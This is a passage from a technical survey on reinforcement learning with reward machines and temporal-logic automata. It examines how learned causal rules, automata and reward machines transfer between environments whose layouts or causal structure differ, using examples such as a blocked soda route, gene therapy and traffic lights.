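The automaton for this formula has five states, which count how many of the four rooms the robot has visited in the right order. The planner searches over pairs of a fact list and an automaton state, and considers only actions whose learned preconditions hold. The robot needs the key to go from room 1 to room 4, and can get it only by passing through room 8. Without any change to the user's instruction, every plan that completes the task therefore includes room 8, and the most efficient one visits it between rooms 2 and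 1.

Xu and Fekri argue that QRM would do worse here because it solves each leg of the trip separately, so it would go from room 2 to room 1 and only then turn back for the key. A method that rewards each leg on its own would do this. But the QRM update in their appendix passes values back from one leg to the previous one, so an agent that can observe whether it has the key would eventually learn the shorter route. The advantage of planning is that the robot doesn't have to discover this route by trial and error for every new instruction.

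If the instruction also prohibited room 8, the search would find no plan. If the learned rules were accurate, the user would then know before the robot moved that the task was impossible.

### Rooms, coloured balls and blocks

The 2022 experiments used randomly generated instructions in three simulated domains: the rooms, a two-link arm that touches coloured balls, and a gripper that stacks blocks. In all three, the robot with learned rules outperformed both ordinary Q-learning over the same high-level actions and QRM, which did worst. When the robot received new instructions, it adapted more than five times as fast as the Q-learning agent.

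Some of the learned rules were incomplete. Under the rules learned for the arm, it must touch red before green and blue before yellow. Elsewhere, the paper gives a different example of the constraints, in which green requires both red and blue, so it is hard to tell whether the robot found them all. In the block domain, the printed rule for putting a block on the table does not free the block that was underneath. A planner using this rule would rule out picking up the lower block next, although a real gripper could do it. A missing effect can therefore make a possible task look impossible, as a false rule in a causal diagram can.

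Xu and Fekri tested the learned rules on new instructions, but did not report a comparison between environments with different causal structure. Some of their rules would suit such a test better than others. The rule "a key opens locks of its own colour" applies to any map with such locks, wherever they are, while "red before green" describes one arrangement of balls.

### A hidden pattern that changes the dynamics

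These preconditions concern single actions, and the state contains all the facts needed to check them. In a September 2026 paper, Corazza and colleagues study a harder case, in which an action's effect depends on the order of earlier events that the state does not record. They call their method Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning (TCIRL).

The environment has two phases, each with its own transition probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$. An LTLf formula $\varphi_c$, which the agent does not know, determines when the environment switches:

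$$P(s' \mid \text{history}, a) = \begin{cases} P_2(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if the labels so far satisfy } \varphi_c \\ P_1(s' \mid s, a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Once the formula is true, it stays true, so the switch is permanent. The reward depends only on the current transition.

In the main example, an agent treats a patient on a five-by-five grid with four gene sites and a medicine cell. The symptom level starts at 5 on a scale from 0 to 9. In the first phase, it rises by 1 with probability 0.75 at each step. Once the agent has visited sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, even with other visits in between, the level falls by 1 with the same probability. Medicine immediately lowers the level by 5, but a second dose within nine steps ends the episode. The reward at each step is higher when the symptom level is lower. An agent that sees only its position and the patient's condition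 cannot tell whether to visit site 2 or site 4 next.

The agent never observes the phase directly, so a person who knows the domain names two *markers*, one that can occur only in the first phase and one only in the second. Here, a rise in symptoms proves that the switch had not happened, and a fall without medicine proves that it had. The person doesn't need to know which sites matter. Markers appear at random, but unless the agent gives medicine or the symptoms are already at their maximum, the chance of seeing no rise in three steps of the first phase is only $0.25^3$, or 1.6%.

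### From markers to an automaton

TCIRL represents its current guess about $\varphi_c$ as an automaton that accepts once the switch has happened. The first automaton has one state and never accepts. Suppose the agent visits sites 1 and 2, sees the symptoms rise, visits sites 1 and 4, and sees them fall without medicine. The fall contradicts the automaton, so the agent stores the episode as a counterexample.

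A SAT solver, which looks for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, then searches for a new automaton. The formula's variables describe which state follows which on each label and which states accept. The automaton must reject every stored beginning that a first-phase marker follows, accept every one that a second-phase marker follows, and never leave an accepting state. The solver tries automata with one state, then two, and so on, and takes the first that meets these constraints.

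A one-state automaton cannot fit this episode, because it would have to reject before the rise and accept before the fall. A two-state automaton has to switch states on the first visit to site 4. If the agent later visits site 4 first and the symptoms still rise, this automaton fails too, and the solver searches again with both episodes. The solver never proposes a refuted automaton again, because each new one has to fit all the stored evidence.

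Between revisions, the agent runs Q-learning over pairs of an environment state and an automaton state. When the automaton changes, each new automaton state starts with the values of the old one that it most often coincides with in the stored episodes. This sped up learning but did not affect final performance.

QRM updates every machine state after each step, but here the update must be restricted because the automaton state, unlike the state of a reward machine, determines which transition probabilities apply. A step from the first phase can therefore update only the states that belong to that phase.

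### The two convergence theorems

Corazza and colleagues prove that the automaton eventually stops changing, with probability 1, and then gives the correct phase for every attainable history that has not ended. The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The environment has two phases and switches permanently, as described above.
- Each marker occurs only in its own phase, and every wrong automaton has some possible episode whose markers would expose it.
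- The agent keeps choosing random actions with at least some fixed positive probability.
- Episodes are long enough to contain the counterexamples.

The proof uses the fact that the true automaton always fits the evidence. If the true automaton has $n$ states, the solver never needs more than $n$. There are finitely many automata with at most $n$ states, and the solver never chooses one again after it fails, so the revisions must stop. They cannot stop at a wrong automaton, because the agent would eventually encounter an episode that refutes it.

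A second theorem states that, under the usual conditions for Q-learning, the agent's values then converge to the optimal values and its policy is optimal in the real environment.

An episode length of $|S| \cdot n^2$ is always sufficient, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states. The gene grid has about 2,500 states and its automaton has five, so the formula gives 62,500 steps. The experiments found the right automaton with episodes of 100 steps, so the bound is very conservative.

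The assumption about markers is the most fragile because the solver treats every marker as certain. A single misread symptom level can impose a false constraint, and if a correct marker later contradicts that constraint, no automaton of any size can satisfy both. The published program stops with an error if it finds no solution with up to ten states.

### Gene therapy and traffic lights

In the second case study, unlike in the first, the switch is harmful. An agent controls three traffic lights in a row, exactly one of which is red. At each step it can hold the red light where it is or advance it to the next junction, and two advances in a row end the episode. Three consecutive hold-advance pairs make the route attractive enough to draw extra traffic from then on. The markers are two or more departures in one step, which can happen only before the switch, and two or more arrivals, which can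 happen only after it.

Each agent trained for 500,000 steps in each of 50 independent runs. An episode earns at most 100.

| Agent | Gene therapy | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with the true automaton | 83.7 | 64.3 |
| TCIRL | 83.6 | 64.2 |
| Deep Q-network that sees the last four observations | 38.1 | 46.1 |
| Q-learning without an automaton | 32.0 | 21.2 |
| Deep Q-network that sees the current observation | 10.6 | 29.3 |

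In gene therapy, plain Q-learning usually started with a dose of medicine, and it was still in the first phase at the end of 58% of its evaluation episodes. Late in training, every TCIRL run triggered the switch in at least 98% of its episodes, and few of them used any medicine. In traffic, TCIRL triggered the harmful switch in 2.8% of episodes, compared with 41.3% for the deep network with four observations and 88.4% for the one with a single observation.

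TCIRL thus lost almost nothing by having to learn the automaton. The comparison with the deep networks is weaker evidence, as Corazza and colleagues acknowledge. They found that an agent can earn 63.2 in traffic by repeating a fixed cycle of five actions, which it can follow by looking at the last four observations. The deep network therefore had enough memory to do nearly as well as TCIRL but did not learn to. TCIRL also falls short of the best possible policy, which earns 68.3.

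### Reusing the learned automaton

Corazza and colleagues learned each automaton from scratch and never used one in a second environment, but their gene therapy results suggest that one could be reused. All 50 runs in that experiment ended with exactly the true automaton. It would still be correct for a second patient whose disease progressed faster but responded to the same sequence of sites, because it contains the order of events and no probabilities.

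In the traffic environment, every run ended with an automaton that was correct there, but the automata differed from the true one, and from each other, on sequences with two advances in a row. No marker can follow such a sequence, because the episode is over. If a target system allowed two advances in a row, these automata could output the wrong phase.

If the second patient needed a different sequence, the markers would reveal the error as long as the agent kept exploring. But someone would first have to delete the counterexamples stored for the first patient, because otherwise the solver would look for one automaton that fits both patients, and there may not be one. The markers also need checking, because a patient's symptoms may sometimes improve by themselves during the first phase, and such a recovery would not show that the treatment worked.

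### Scoring candidate causes

TCIRL works with events that either happen or don't, but some causes are a matter of degree, such as a temperature that has to stay high for long enough. Partovi Aria and Xu (2025), in *Mining Causal Signal Temporal Logic Formulas for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, learn such causes as formulas in *signal temporal logic*, which describe numerical quantities within time windows. A run's *robustness* for a formula is the margin by which the run satisfies or violates it. If the formula requires water to reach 90 degrees within ten steps, a run that peaks at 93 in that time has a robustness of 3, and one that peaks at 80 has a robustness of −10.

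The user supplies the effect and an initial cause formula, and the method adjusts the cause to maximise

$$J = -E + \lambda_S S + \lambda_N N$$

- *Sufficiency* $S$ is the average robustness of the effect in runs where the cause is made to hold.
- *Necessity* $N$ is high if the effect clearly fails in runs where the cause is made not to hold.
- *Existence* $E$ is small if the runs clearly contain the cause, which is why it has a minus sign.

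The weights $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_N$ set the balance between them.

Suppose the effect is a cup with at least 200 ml of coffee, and the candidate cause is water of at least 90 degrees. Two runs with water of at least 90 degrees produce 210 and 220 ml, so $S$ is 15. Two runs with cooler water produce 0 and 20 ml, so the average robustness is −190 and $N$ is 190. A threshold of 60 degrees would score lower on sufficiency, because lukewarm water would satisfy the cause but leave the cup empty.

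The paper's pseudocode does not match its definition of $N$. The pseudocode raises $e$ to the power of 190, which gives an 83-digit number. Unless someone rescales the quantities first, the necessity score would be so large that the other two scores would have almost no effect.

To compute the scores, the method takes runs in which the effect failed and simulates them again with the cause switched on or off. The scores therefore test causation better than a rule about which events follow which. In the small office of Paliwal and colleagues, for example, a simulation that gave the agent key 2 in the corridor would show that the one-way door, not the key, traps the agent. The method needs a simulator, or a good enough model, in which one can change individual variables. *A Logic-Based Approach to Causal Discovery* (2025) avoids this requirement by learning diagrams of signal temporal logic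 formulas from recorded time series, but recordings alone make it harder to rule out a common cause such as the one-way door.

Each evaluation takes many simulated runs, so Partovi Aria and Xu choose the candidates by *Bayesian optimisation*. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the tested formulas to estimate the scores of untested ones and the uncertainty of each estimate. The method next tries the formula with the highest optimistic estimate. Their bound on the gap to the best possible score shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. The bound applies only to the score, so if the true cause does not fit the form of the user's formula, the method converges to the best-scoring wrong formula.

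### Gene networks and power grids

The 2025 paper tests the method on a gene grid similar to the one in TCIRL and on nine junctions with traffic lights. *Inferring Causal Graph Temporal Logic Formulas to Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Partovi Aria and Xu, 2026) uses formulas that can also refer to neighbours in a network. In one case study, a cell recovers only if it has a certain combination of mutations, at least one neighbouring cell is in a supportive state, and the agent edits three genes in order within fixed time windows. The disease then disappears between steps 12 and 15. The other case study is a standard test model of a power grid with 14 connection points.

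In all four environments, the agents that learned causal formulas outperformed both ordinary Q-learning and a method that adds imagined rewards for alternative situations. Both papers present the comparison only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. Neither paper tests a learned formula in a second environment.

Some of these formulas would be risky to transfer because their "effects" are actions of the agent. In the traffic formula, a long queue, slow cars and heavy inflow lead to a green light, but the agent controls the light. In the power formula, generation increases when a point has low voltage and no neighbour with adequate voltage, but the agent controls the generators. Each formula describes what a good controller does in its own network, and a grid with the same physics but different lines might need a different response. The gene formula is closer to a law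 of the environment, because the agent makes the edits and the disease responds.

*Learning Causal Dynamics and Reward Machines* (2025), by Partovi Aria, Kim and colleagues, combines learning the dynamics with learning the task. The 2026 paper cites it as earlier work.

### Learning the task instead of the environment

Joint inference of reward machines and policies (JIRP), by Xu and colleagues, is much like TCIRL, which adopted its way of encoding automata for the solver. The JIRP agent starts with a guess, stores every episode that contradicts it, and searches for the smallest machine that fits. It compares the machine with the rewards it receives, so it learns what the task rewards, whereas the TCIRL agent compares its automaton with markers and so learns how the environment responds.

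In the gene therapy task, the reward depends only on the current symptom level, and history matters only for the dynamics. Corazza and colleagues point out that a machine inferred from rewards therefore could not track the phase. In the coffee task, history matters for the reward but not for the dynamics, since the building works the same way whether or not the agent is carrying coffee.

JIRP did well against other methods of its time. With the simulated car, it found an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while Q-learning with a record of past events and a hierarchical method stayed near zero reward for up to two million. In an office grid, it needed 150,000 steps, while the others had reached only 60% of the optimal reward after 200,000. Finding the smallest machine is computationally hard, so these experiments used a faster procedure that merges states as long as the result fits the data,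 but has no convergence guarantee. Xu and colleagues learned a new machine for each task and did not test any of them in a second environment.

### How a learned machine absorbs the building

A reward machine inferred from rewards can leave out part of the task when the building's layout guarantees that part. Suppose the task is to bring coffee to the office, the only way into the office leads past the coffee machine, and the agent picks up a cup whenever it passes. The agent then always arrives with coffee and earns 1, and the episode ends. A reward machine with a single state that rewards reaching the office fits every possible episode. The true reward machine needs another state to record whether the agent has coffee. JIRP prefers small reward machines, so it infers the wrong one, and more episodes in this building cannot correct the mistake.

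If the target building has a second entrance, the learned machine rewards an agent that walks in empty-handed. If the agent still receives the author's rewards there, it would get 0 where the machine predicts 1, and JIRP would revise the machine. This error is most dangerous when the learned machine replaces the original source of reward, which is often the reason for transferring it.

The merging procedure can cause the opposite mistake. When the data do not show how the machine should respond to a label, the procedure sends it to a state with a fixed, arbitrary output. If that output is 0 and an agent delivers soda in an open-plan building, a machine learned in the building with the flower pot could enter a state that never gives another reward.

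Other ways of learning a reward machine have similar problems. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) infers the machine from an expert's behaviour instead of from rewards. An expert who knows about the flower pot never fetches soda, so the expert's behaviour doesn't show whether soda is worth anything. A separate paper, *Learning Reward Machines*, uses machines learned from experience to solve tasks in which the agent cannot observe the whole state. The machine must then also store hidden facts about the environment, such as whether the agent has already pulled a lever that unlocks a distant door. If the machine is reused in a building without the lever, nothing in it shows that the lever step came from the old building and not from the task.

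Episodes from a second building can separate the two if the author's rewards are available in both buildings. In the coffee example, a few arrivals through a side entrance would show that the office alone earns nothing. Without a second building, a causal model of the first still helps, because it shows which label sequences the agent could never have produced there. The learned machine's rewards for those sequences are guesses, and a developer can ask the author about any of the sequences that become possible in the target.

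## Reusing a reward machine when events, objects or states differ

A reward machine contains no cells, walls or motor commands, so in principle it can be reused in a larger grid or on a different robot. It works there only if the target environment has a labelling function that detects the machine's events, and each event still means what it did in the source environment.

Several methods reuse reward machines or similar automata across environments with different layouts, objects or robot bodies. The blocked soda route example shows how each would work under a change in causal structure. The source is again the open-plan building, and the target is the one where the agent cannot deliver soda. None of the papers reports this test, but the outcome mostly follows from how each method works.

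### Recognising events in the target

On a grid, the labelling function reports "coffee picked up" when the agent steps onto a particular cell, and a developer can change that cell's coordinates in a minute. If the agent observes camera images instead, the labelling function is usually a trained detector, and somebody has to provide its training data.

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) limits this work to a modest set of recorded runs, which a person labels with the properties that are true at each step. The agent learns from these labels to recognise each property and to estimate how close it is to becoming true. It can then compute its own rewards for any reward machine built from these properties, so a new task in the same environment needs no new labels. More labels may be needed in a new environment, because a detector trained on pictures of one kitchen can fail in another.

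A reward machine makes detection errors more harmful because its state carries their effects into later steps. If a coffee detector wrongly fires on 5% of steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 20-step walk is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A single false alarm moves the machine out of $q_0$, and the agent can then earn a reward for reaching the office without coffee.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, present Prob-IRM, a method that treats each sensor reading as evidence. It uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that an event occurred, and the agent keeps a probability distribution over machine states. Prob-IRM also learns the machine from these uncertain records. It minimizes the sum of the length of the machine's rules and a penalty for each record they fail to explain, so a few misread labels don't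 force it to adopt a more complicated machine. When the agent produces a run that the current machine probably misjudges, Prob-IRM learns a new one. It performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines under various kinds of noise, and better than an agent that used a recurrent neural network as its memory.

These probabilities can become wrong in a new building even if the detector works as before. For example, a detector might fire on 90% of steps with coffee and 5% of steps without it. If one step in ten involves coffee in the source building, a detection is correct with probability 0.67. In a larger target building where only one step in a hundred involves coffee, that probability falls to 0.15. An agent that still uses 0.67 there will be far too confident that it has coffee.

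Errors that always occur in the same place are worse than random ones. If reflections in a steel door trigger the cup detector, the agent can learn to visit the door instead of fetching coffee, as with the cleaning cycle's beep. Prob-IRM's distribution over machine states gives little protection unless its sensor model accounts for the false detections at the door.

The author's own rewards would expose the error if they were available in the target, but learning a new machine might not fix it. If the office detector also fires in the corridor outside, carrying coffee into the corridor and carrying it into the office can produce the same labels but earn rewards of 0 and 1 respectively. A reward machine has to give both the same reward. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) gives a similar example, in which the true labels are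 ∅, {coffee}, ∅, ∅, {office} and the reward arrives at the fifth step. The estimated labels include a false event at the coffee step and place the office one step early. No reward machine can produce the correct rewards from these estimated labels, so the labelling function has to change.

How much the agent loses without exact labels depends on what else it observes. If it sees the full state, it could in principle work out every label, because a label depends only on the state, the action and the next state. But if it cannot see whether its cup is full, the label may have been its only source of that information.

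### Planning on the machine

With working detectors, a reward machine can also provide directions. Azran, Danesh and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study families of tasks that share states and actions but differ in their dynamics or rewards. In their introductory example, a household robot has learned to make coffee in a mug and now has to make it in a glass. A generator, which they take as given, produces a reward machine for each task, and all the machines use the same events. Their method, *contextual pre-planning* (C-PREP), then uses the machine as follows:

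1. Before training, it runs value iteration on the machine, as Corazza and colleagues do.
2. At every step, it looks up the best next transition and adds that transition's label to the input of the agent's neural network. For coffee, the label is first "water boiled" and then "coffee in cup".
3. It uses the machine's values as potentials for reward shaping, so that the agent gets immediate feedback on its progress.

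The network trains on a set of source tasks and then continues training on different target tasks. An agent that has learned to boil water when the input contains "water boiled" can reuse this skill in any task whose reward machine requires it.

In the coffee-or-soda machine, soda has a higher value than coffee, so C-PREP directs the agent to the soda. An agent that follows this direction in the target environment ends up in the trap. With more training, it can learn to ignore the direction, because the direction is only an input to the network and the shaping does not change the optimal policy.

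C-PREP would direct the agent to the coffee if the generator produced a machine that reflected the blocked route. The method therefore works here only if the generator already includes the facts about the door and the pot.

### Measuring whether transfer helped

Azran and colleagues use three measures. Let $h(t)$ be an agent's average return on the target tasks after $t$ steps of training on them.

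- *Jumpstart* is $h(0)$ for the transferred agent, its return before any training on the target.
- *Time to threshold* is the smallest $t$ at which $h(t)$ reaches a chosen level. To avoid depending on one level, Azran and colleagues also average over all levels.
- *Transfer ratio* compares the transferred agent with one trained on the target from scratch:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{transferred}} - A_{\text{scratch}}}{A_{\text{scratch}}}$$

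Here $A$ is the area under the learning curve, estimated by the average return over all training on the target. If the transferred agent averages 0.6 and the agent without transfer averages 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. A negative ratio means that transfer lowered the average return, and −1 means that the transferred agent earned nothing. The ratio doesn't count training on the source tasks, so a positive value doesn't show that transfer reduced the total amount of training.

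The experiments used 6 × 6 grids and five runs per configuration. Every agent in the table below receives a full description of its task, such as the positions of all walls. Agents in the later columns also receive information from the reward machine.

| What changed | Task | Description only | With shaped rewards | With shaped rewards and the last label | With C-PREP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Reach one place | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
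| Locations | Visit several places in any order | −0.99 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Locations | Pick up and drop off passengers | −1.00 | −0.99 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| Walls | Reach one place | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Walls | Visit several places in any order | −0.85 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Walls | Pick up and drop off passengers | −0.94 | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Required order | Visit places in a set order | 0.00 | 2.04 | −0.87 | 0.69 |

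Without the reward machine, earlier training made agents perform much worse in the target environment. In the passenger task with new locations, the plain agent earned almost nothing there, while an agent trained from scratch learned something. C-PREP is the only method in the table with a positive ratio in every row, though its ratio is not always the highest. The 2.04 in the last row means little because the ratio divides by the score of the agents trained from scratch, which was close to 0 in that case.

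C-PREP's advantage is clearest in the passenger task. Its average time to threshold was 42% shorter than the next best method's when locations changed and 23% shorter when walls changed. Its jumpstart was 0.38 against 0.34 when locations changed and 0.52 against 0.38 when walls changed.

Transfer also hurt when Azran and colleagues replaced the task description with an arbitrary identification number. In 60% of those runs, training from scratch would have been better.

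The events also have to be detailed enough to distinguish the tasks. In the first six rows, the machines record only which sector of the map the agent is in, so many different tasks share a machine. Without the full description, C-PREP reached at most half of its usual performance there. When the task was to visit places in a set order, each order had its own machine, and removing the description raised C-PREP's jumpstart from 0.14 to 0.75.

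### Carrying over a teacher's values

Planning on the machine alone ignores how long each event takes to bring about. *Automaton Distillation* (Singireddy, Nwaorgu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a game called Diamond Mine, in which the agent has to bring home either one diamond or ten pieces of gold. The diamond looks quicker in the automaton, where its route has three events (wood, diamond, home) and the gold route has eleven. But the diamond route also requires 30 pieces of iron to make a pickaxe, and the automaton does not record iron.

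Their remedy is to use experience from the source. A *teacher* agent first learns the task there with a deep Q-network. For each automaton state $u$ and label $\ell$, the method averages the teacher's Q-values over all the stored steps on which that transition occurred. If iron takes a long time to collect, discounting lowers the teacher's values for the diamond route, and the averages reflect this. A *student* in the target then mixes the average $\bar Q(u,\ell)$ into its own learning target:

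$$\beta\,\bar Q(u,\ell) + (1-\beta)\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right], \qquad \beta = 0.999^{\,n(u,\ell)}$$

Here $n(u,\ell)$ is the number of times a step with that transition has been used in the student's training. The teacher's weight starts at 1 and falls to a half after 693 uses and a tenth after about 2,300. Singireddy and colleagues prove that a tabular version still converges to the optimal values if the teacher's weight goes to zero.

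The teachers trained on 7 × 7 grids, and the students trained on new 10 × 10 grids, some with added obstacles, or in a continuous space. Averaged over 20 runs, students with a teacher's values learned faster than the alternatives in all three games on the larger grids. In the continuous versions, they learned much faster than agents that started from scratch. The teacher's network could not have transferred to the continuous space, where the states and actions are different, but the averages could because they refer only to the automaton.

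The method assumes that both environments use the same automaton and events. According to Singireddy and colleagues, the method works when the best policies in both follow similar paths through the automaton. The blocked soda route breaks the second condition. A teacher that delivered soda in the open-plan building assigns a high value to picking it up, so the student initially prefers the soda. Each failed trip adds steps to the student's stored experience, and the teacher's weight on those transitions shrinks as the student trains on them. The student loses time but can recover, whereas training never corrects an outdated rule that ends the episode at the soda cell.

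If transfer ran in the opposite direction, a teacher from the building with the trap would assign soda a low value. A student in an open-plan building would start with that unjustifiably low value, which would rise only if the student kept trying soda.

Singireddy and colleagues also argue that planning on an automaton with loops can make training slower than ordinary learning. In their Blind Craftsman game, the agent alternates between collecting wood and making tools, and the automaton does not record how many rounds the agent needs.

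### Inferring the target's formula from its successes

*Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Topcu, 2019) does not assume a written specification. Its tasks involve timing. In the source, a robot on a 9 × 9 grid has to reach a green region, stay there for at least 4 steps, and then reach a yellow region within 40 steps. In the target, the regions are in different places and the robot has to stay for 5 steps. The robot is not given the regions' locations in either environment.

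The robot first trains for 10,000 episodes in each environment. A search then looks for a formula that separates the successful runs from the failures. For the source, it found "reach the green region between steps 1 and 15 and stay for 4 steps, then reach the yellow region between steps 21 and 39". The target's formula had the same form with different regions and times. Xu and Topcu call the target task *logically transferable* from the source task if the two sets of runs fit formulas with the same arrangement of operators such as "eventually" and "always". The target's formula may also join several copies of that arrangement with "or".

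The formulas are approximate because their required form keeps the time windows apart. The source formula, for example, rejects a run that reaches the yellow region at step 15, which the real task allows. This does limited harm because the robot still trains on the real rewards, and the formulas only provide memory, in the form of automata with clocks, and a way to match the two tasks. A robot two cells left of the target's green region starts with the Q-values it learned two cells left of the source's green region, at the matching stage and the nearest clock time. Adding the automaton's memory to the state improved sample efficiency by up to a factor of ten, and copying the Q-values improved it by up to another factor of ten.

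This method handles the blocked soda route better than the previous ones. Suppose the successful runs in the source fetch soda. In the target, every successful run fetches coffee, so the inferred formula is about coffee. "Reach the soda, then the office" and "reach the coffee, then the office" have the same structure, so the robot can approach the coffee using what it learned about approaching the soda. It needs no rule about the door or the pot, but the copied values don't account for walls, so the robot may run into one.

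This requires the robot to succeed several times in the target before any transfer can begin, and in the experiment only 19 of the 10,000 target episodes were successful. If random exploration never succeeded in the new building, there would be no formula to infer. The matching also doesn't depend on what the regions mean, so it can't distinguish watering the plants and then locking up from fetching coffee and then going to the office, which has the same structure.

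### Machines that refer to kinds of object

An ordinary reward machine refers to each object individually, so it no longer matches the task when the number of objects changes. For the task "visit all yellow checkpoints in any order", each added checkpoint doubles the number of states, as each door did in the four-door task. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac et al., 2025) introduces first-order reward machines, whose transitions can refer to "every yellow checkpoint" or "some blue checkpoint". The same machine then works for any number of checkpoints and needs only one state for visiting all the yellow ones.

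A transition labelled "some" fires as soon as the agent reaches one suitable object. A transition labelled "every" fires once the agent has encountered all objects of that kind, possibly at different steps, since the machine entered its current state. The agent still has to remember which objects it has visited, so Ardon and colleagues add one bit per object to the agent's state. There are as many combinations of visited and unvisited objects as before, but their number no longer affects the size of the machine.

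The smaller machines are also easier to infer from experience. In a task that required visiting at least one blue checkpoint, every yellow checkpoint, checkpoint 7 and then the goal, the method found the correct machine, while a comparable method for ordinary reward machines ran out of time.

For transfer, Ardon and colleagues gave each machine state its own policy. They learned a machine and its policies with two yellow checkpoints and reused them in environments with four and six. The policy for going to the goal stayed the same, and only the policy for visiting the yellow checkpoints needed more training. Learning was much faster than for an agent starting from scratch. That agent had to learn both the machine and the policies, so the published curves do not show how much of the speedup came from reusing each.

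This approach assumes that the kinds of object keep their meaning and that the task has the same stages. On the soda route, whether the task can still be completed depends on the quantifier. "Fetch some drink, then go to the office" is still possible because coffee also counts as a drink, although the agent has to discover that it can't reach the office after visiting the soda. "Visit every drink, then go to the office" becomes impossible because the agent has to visit the soda.

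A related problem arises if a checkpoint is behind a locked door. If the list of checkpoints comes from a map, the transition for "every yellow checkpoint" never fires and the agent never earns a reward. During learning, however, Ardon and colleagues' method takes its list of objects from the agent's own runs. This list would omit any checkpoint the agent has never reached, so "every checkpoint" would mean "every checkpoint found so far", and the task would look complete when it was not.

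### Translating rewards between different bodies

Sometimes the states of the two environments do not correspond. For example, a four-legged robot and a one-legged hopper have different joints, and the robot's stride doesn't match the hopper's jump step for step. Earlier methods for transferring rewards between domains have difficulty when states cannot be paired and runs cannot be aligned in time. *Reward Translation via Reward Machine in Semi-Alignable MDPs* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a looser relationship between environments, called *semi-alignable*, and uses reward machines to connect them.

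GPT-4 writes one reward machine for the source environment and one for the target from descriptions of the observations, actions and goal. The method uses the source's optimal value function to add frequent rewards to the source's machine. It then uses graph matching to find corresponding parts of the two machines and copies the rewards to the target's machine. The target agent trains on these rewards with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

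Hua and colleagues tested the method on simulated ant, hopper and half-cheetah robots and report significantly more efficient training. They acknowledge that it is still hard to construct suitable machines and work out how they correspond in complex tasks.

A good match is especially important because the match determines which achievements the agent is rewarded for. In the coffee-or-soda machine, the paths through good coffee and through soda have the same shape because in both the agent picks something up and takes it to the office. Matching by shape alone could confuse the two, so the method would also have to compare what the events mean.

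Even a perfect match would not help with the blocked route. The source's value function assigns a high value to holding a soda, and the method would copy this value to a building where the soda is useless. If the copied rewards were not potential-based shaping rewards, they could change the optimal policy, for example by rewarding the agent for repeatedly picking up soda.

### Changes of layout and changes in what can follow what

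The experiments varied a great deal between source and target, but mostly in ways that left the rewarded orders of events possible.

| Method | What the experiments changed | What the method assumes stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| C-PREP | Locations, walls or the required visiting order | States, actions and the vocabulary of events |
| Automaton distillation | Grid size, object positions, obstacles, and movement in cells or in continuous space | The automaton, its events and roughly the best path through it |
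| Transfer of temporal logic formulas | Positions of the regions, waiting times and grid size | Actions and the structure of the formula |
| First-order reward machines | Number of objects | Kinds of object and stages of the task |
| Reward translation | Simulated robot environments | Enough common structure to match the machines |

The experiments with new walls come closest to a change in causal structure. A wall between two sectors of the map stops the agent from going directly from one to the other, so some sequences of sector labels become impossible. But Azran and colleagues generate a new machine from the new map, and that machine allows a move between two sectors only if the map does. The agent therefore receives correct information about the target environment and doesn't have to cope with outdated information. Changing the required visiting order, by contrast, alters the task but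 leaves the map the same.

Singireddy and colleagues added obstacles that make routes longer, and Ardon and colleagues added checkpoints that make the task longer. Neither group designed its experiment to block a rewarded route or to add a precondition that the machine omits.

A locked office would be hard for most of these methods. C-PREP would direct an agent with coffee to the office, although the agent first has to fetch the key from reception. A teacher from the unlocked building would have no separate value for holding a key, and a first-order machine or a translated reward would not include the key either. The formulas of Xu and Topcu could include the trip to reception, because every successful run in the target would contain it. But the target's formula would then have a stage that the source's lacks, so the search for a formula with the same structure might fail, and the agent would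 have to learn the task without transfer.

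## What explicit causal knowledge adds to transfer

An agent with unlimited practice in the target building needs no causal knowledge. It can keep its reward machine, run QRM, and learn about the locked office, the key and the trap by trial and error. Causal knowledge becomes valuable when practice is slow, expensive or dangerous, because the agent then has very little experience from which to learn how a new door or a missing pot affects its task. A developer can write this knowledge down, but the agent may also learn it, and some theorems suggest that a sufficiently adaptable agent has it even if nobody programmed it in.

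### A causal model of the soda route

Three variables are enough to model why the agent cannot deliver soda. $T$ is 1 if the door to the soda opens both ways, $P$ is 1 if the flower pot stands in the other exit, and $F$ is 1 if a free path runs from the soda to the office. In a structural causal model, each of them has its own equation:

$$T := N_T, \qquad P := N_P, \qquad F := \max(T,\; 1-P)$$

$N_T$ and $N_P$ stand for the architect's and the caretaker's choices, whose causes are outside the model. In the original building $T$ is 0 and $P$ is 1, so $F$ is 0.

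Removing the pot is an intervention on $P$, which causal modellers write as $\text{do}(P=0)$. It does not change the other equations, so $F$ becomes 1. A *changed mechanism* replaces an equation. If builders wall up the exit where the pot stands, the last equation becomes $F := T$, and removing the pot no longer changes $F$.

After such a change, a developer can use this model to compute $F$ for the new building, then keep the temporal rule about soda if $F$ is 0 and delete it if $F$ is 1. The product construction of Corazza and colleagues then gives the correct optimal return, 0.91 or 1, from the same reward machine.

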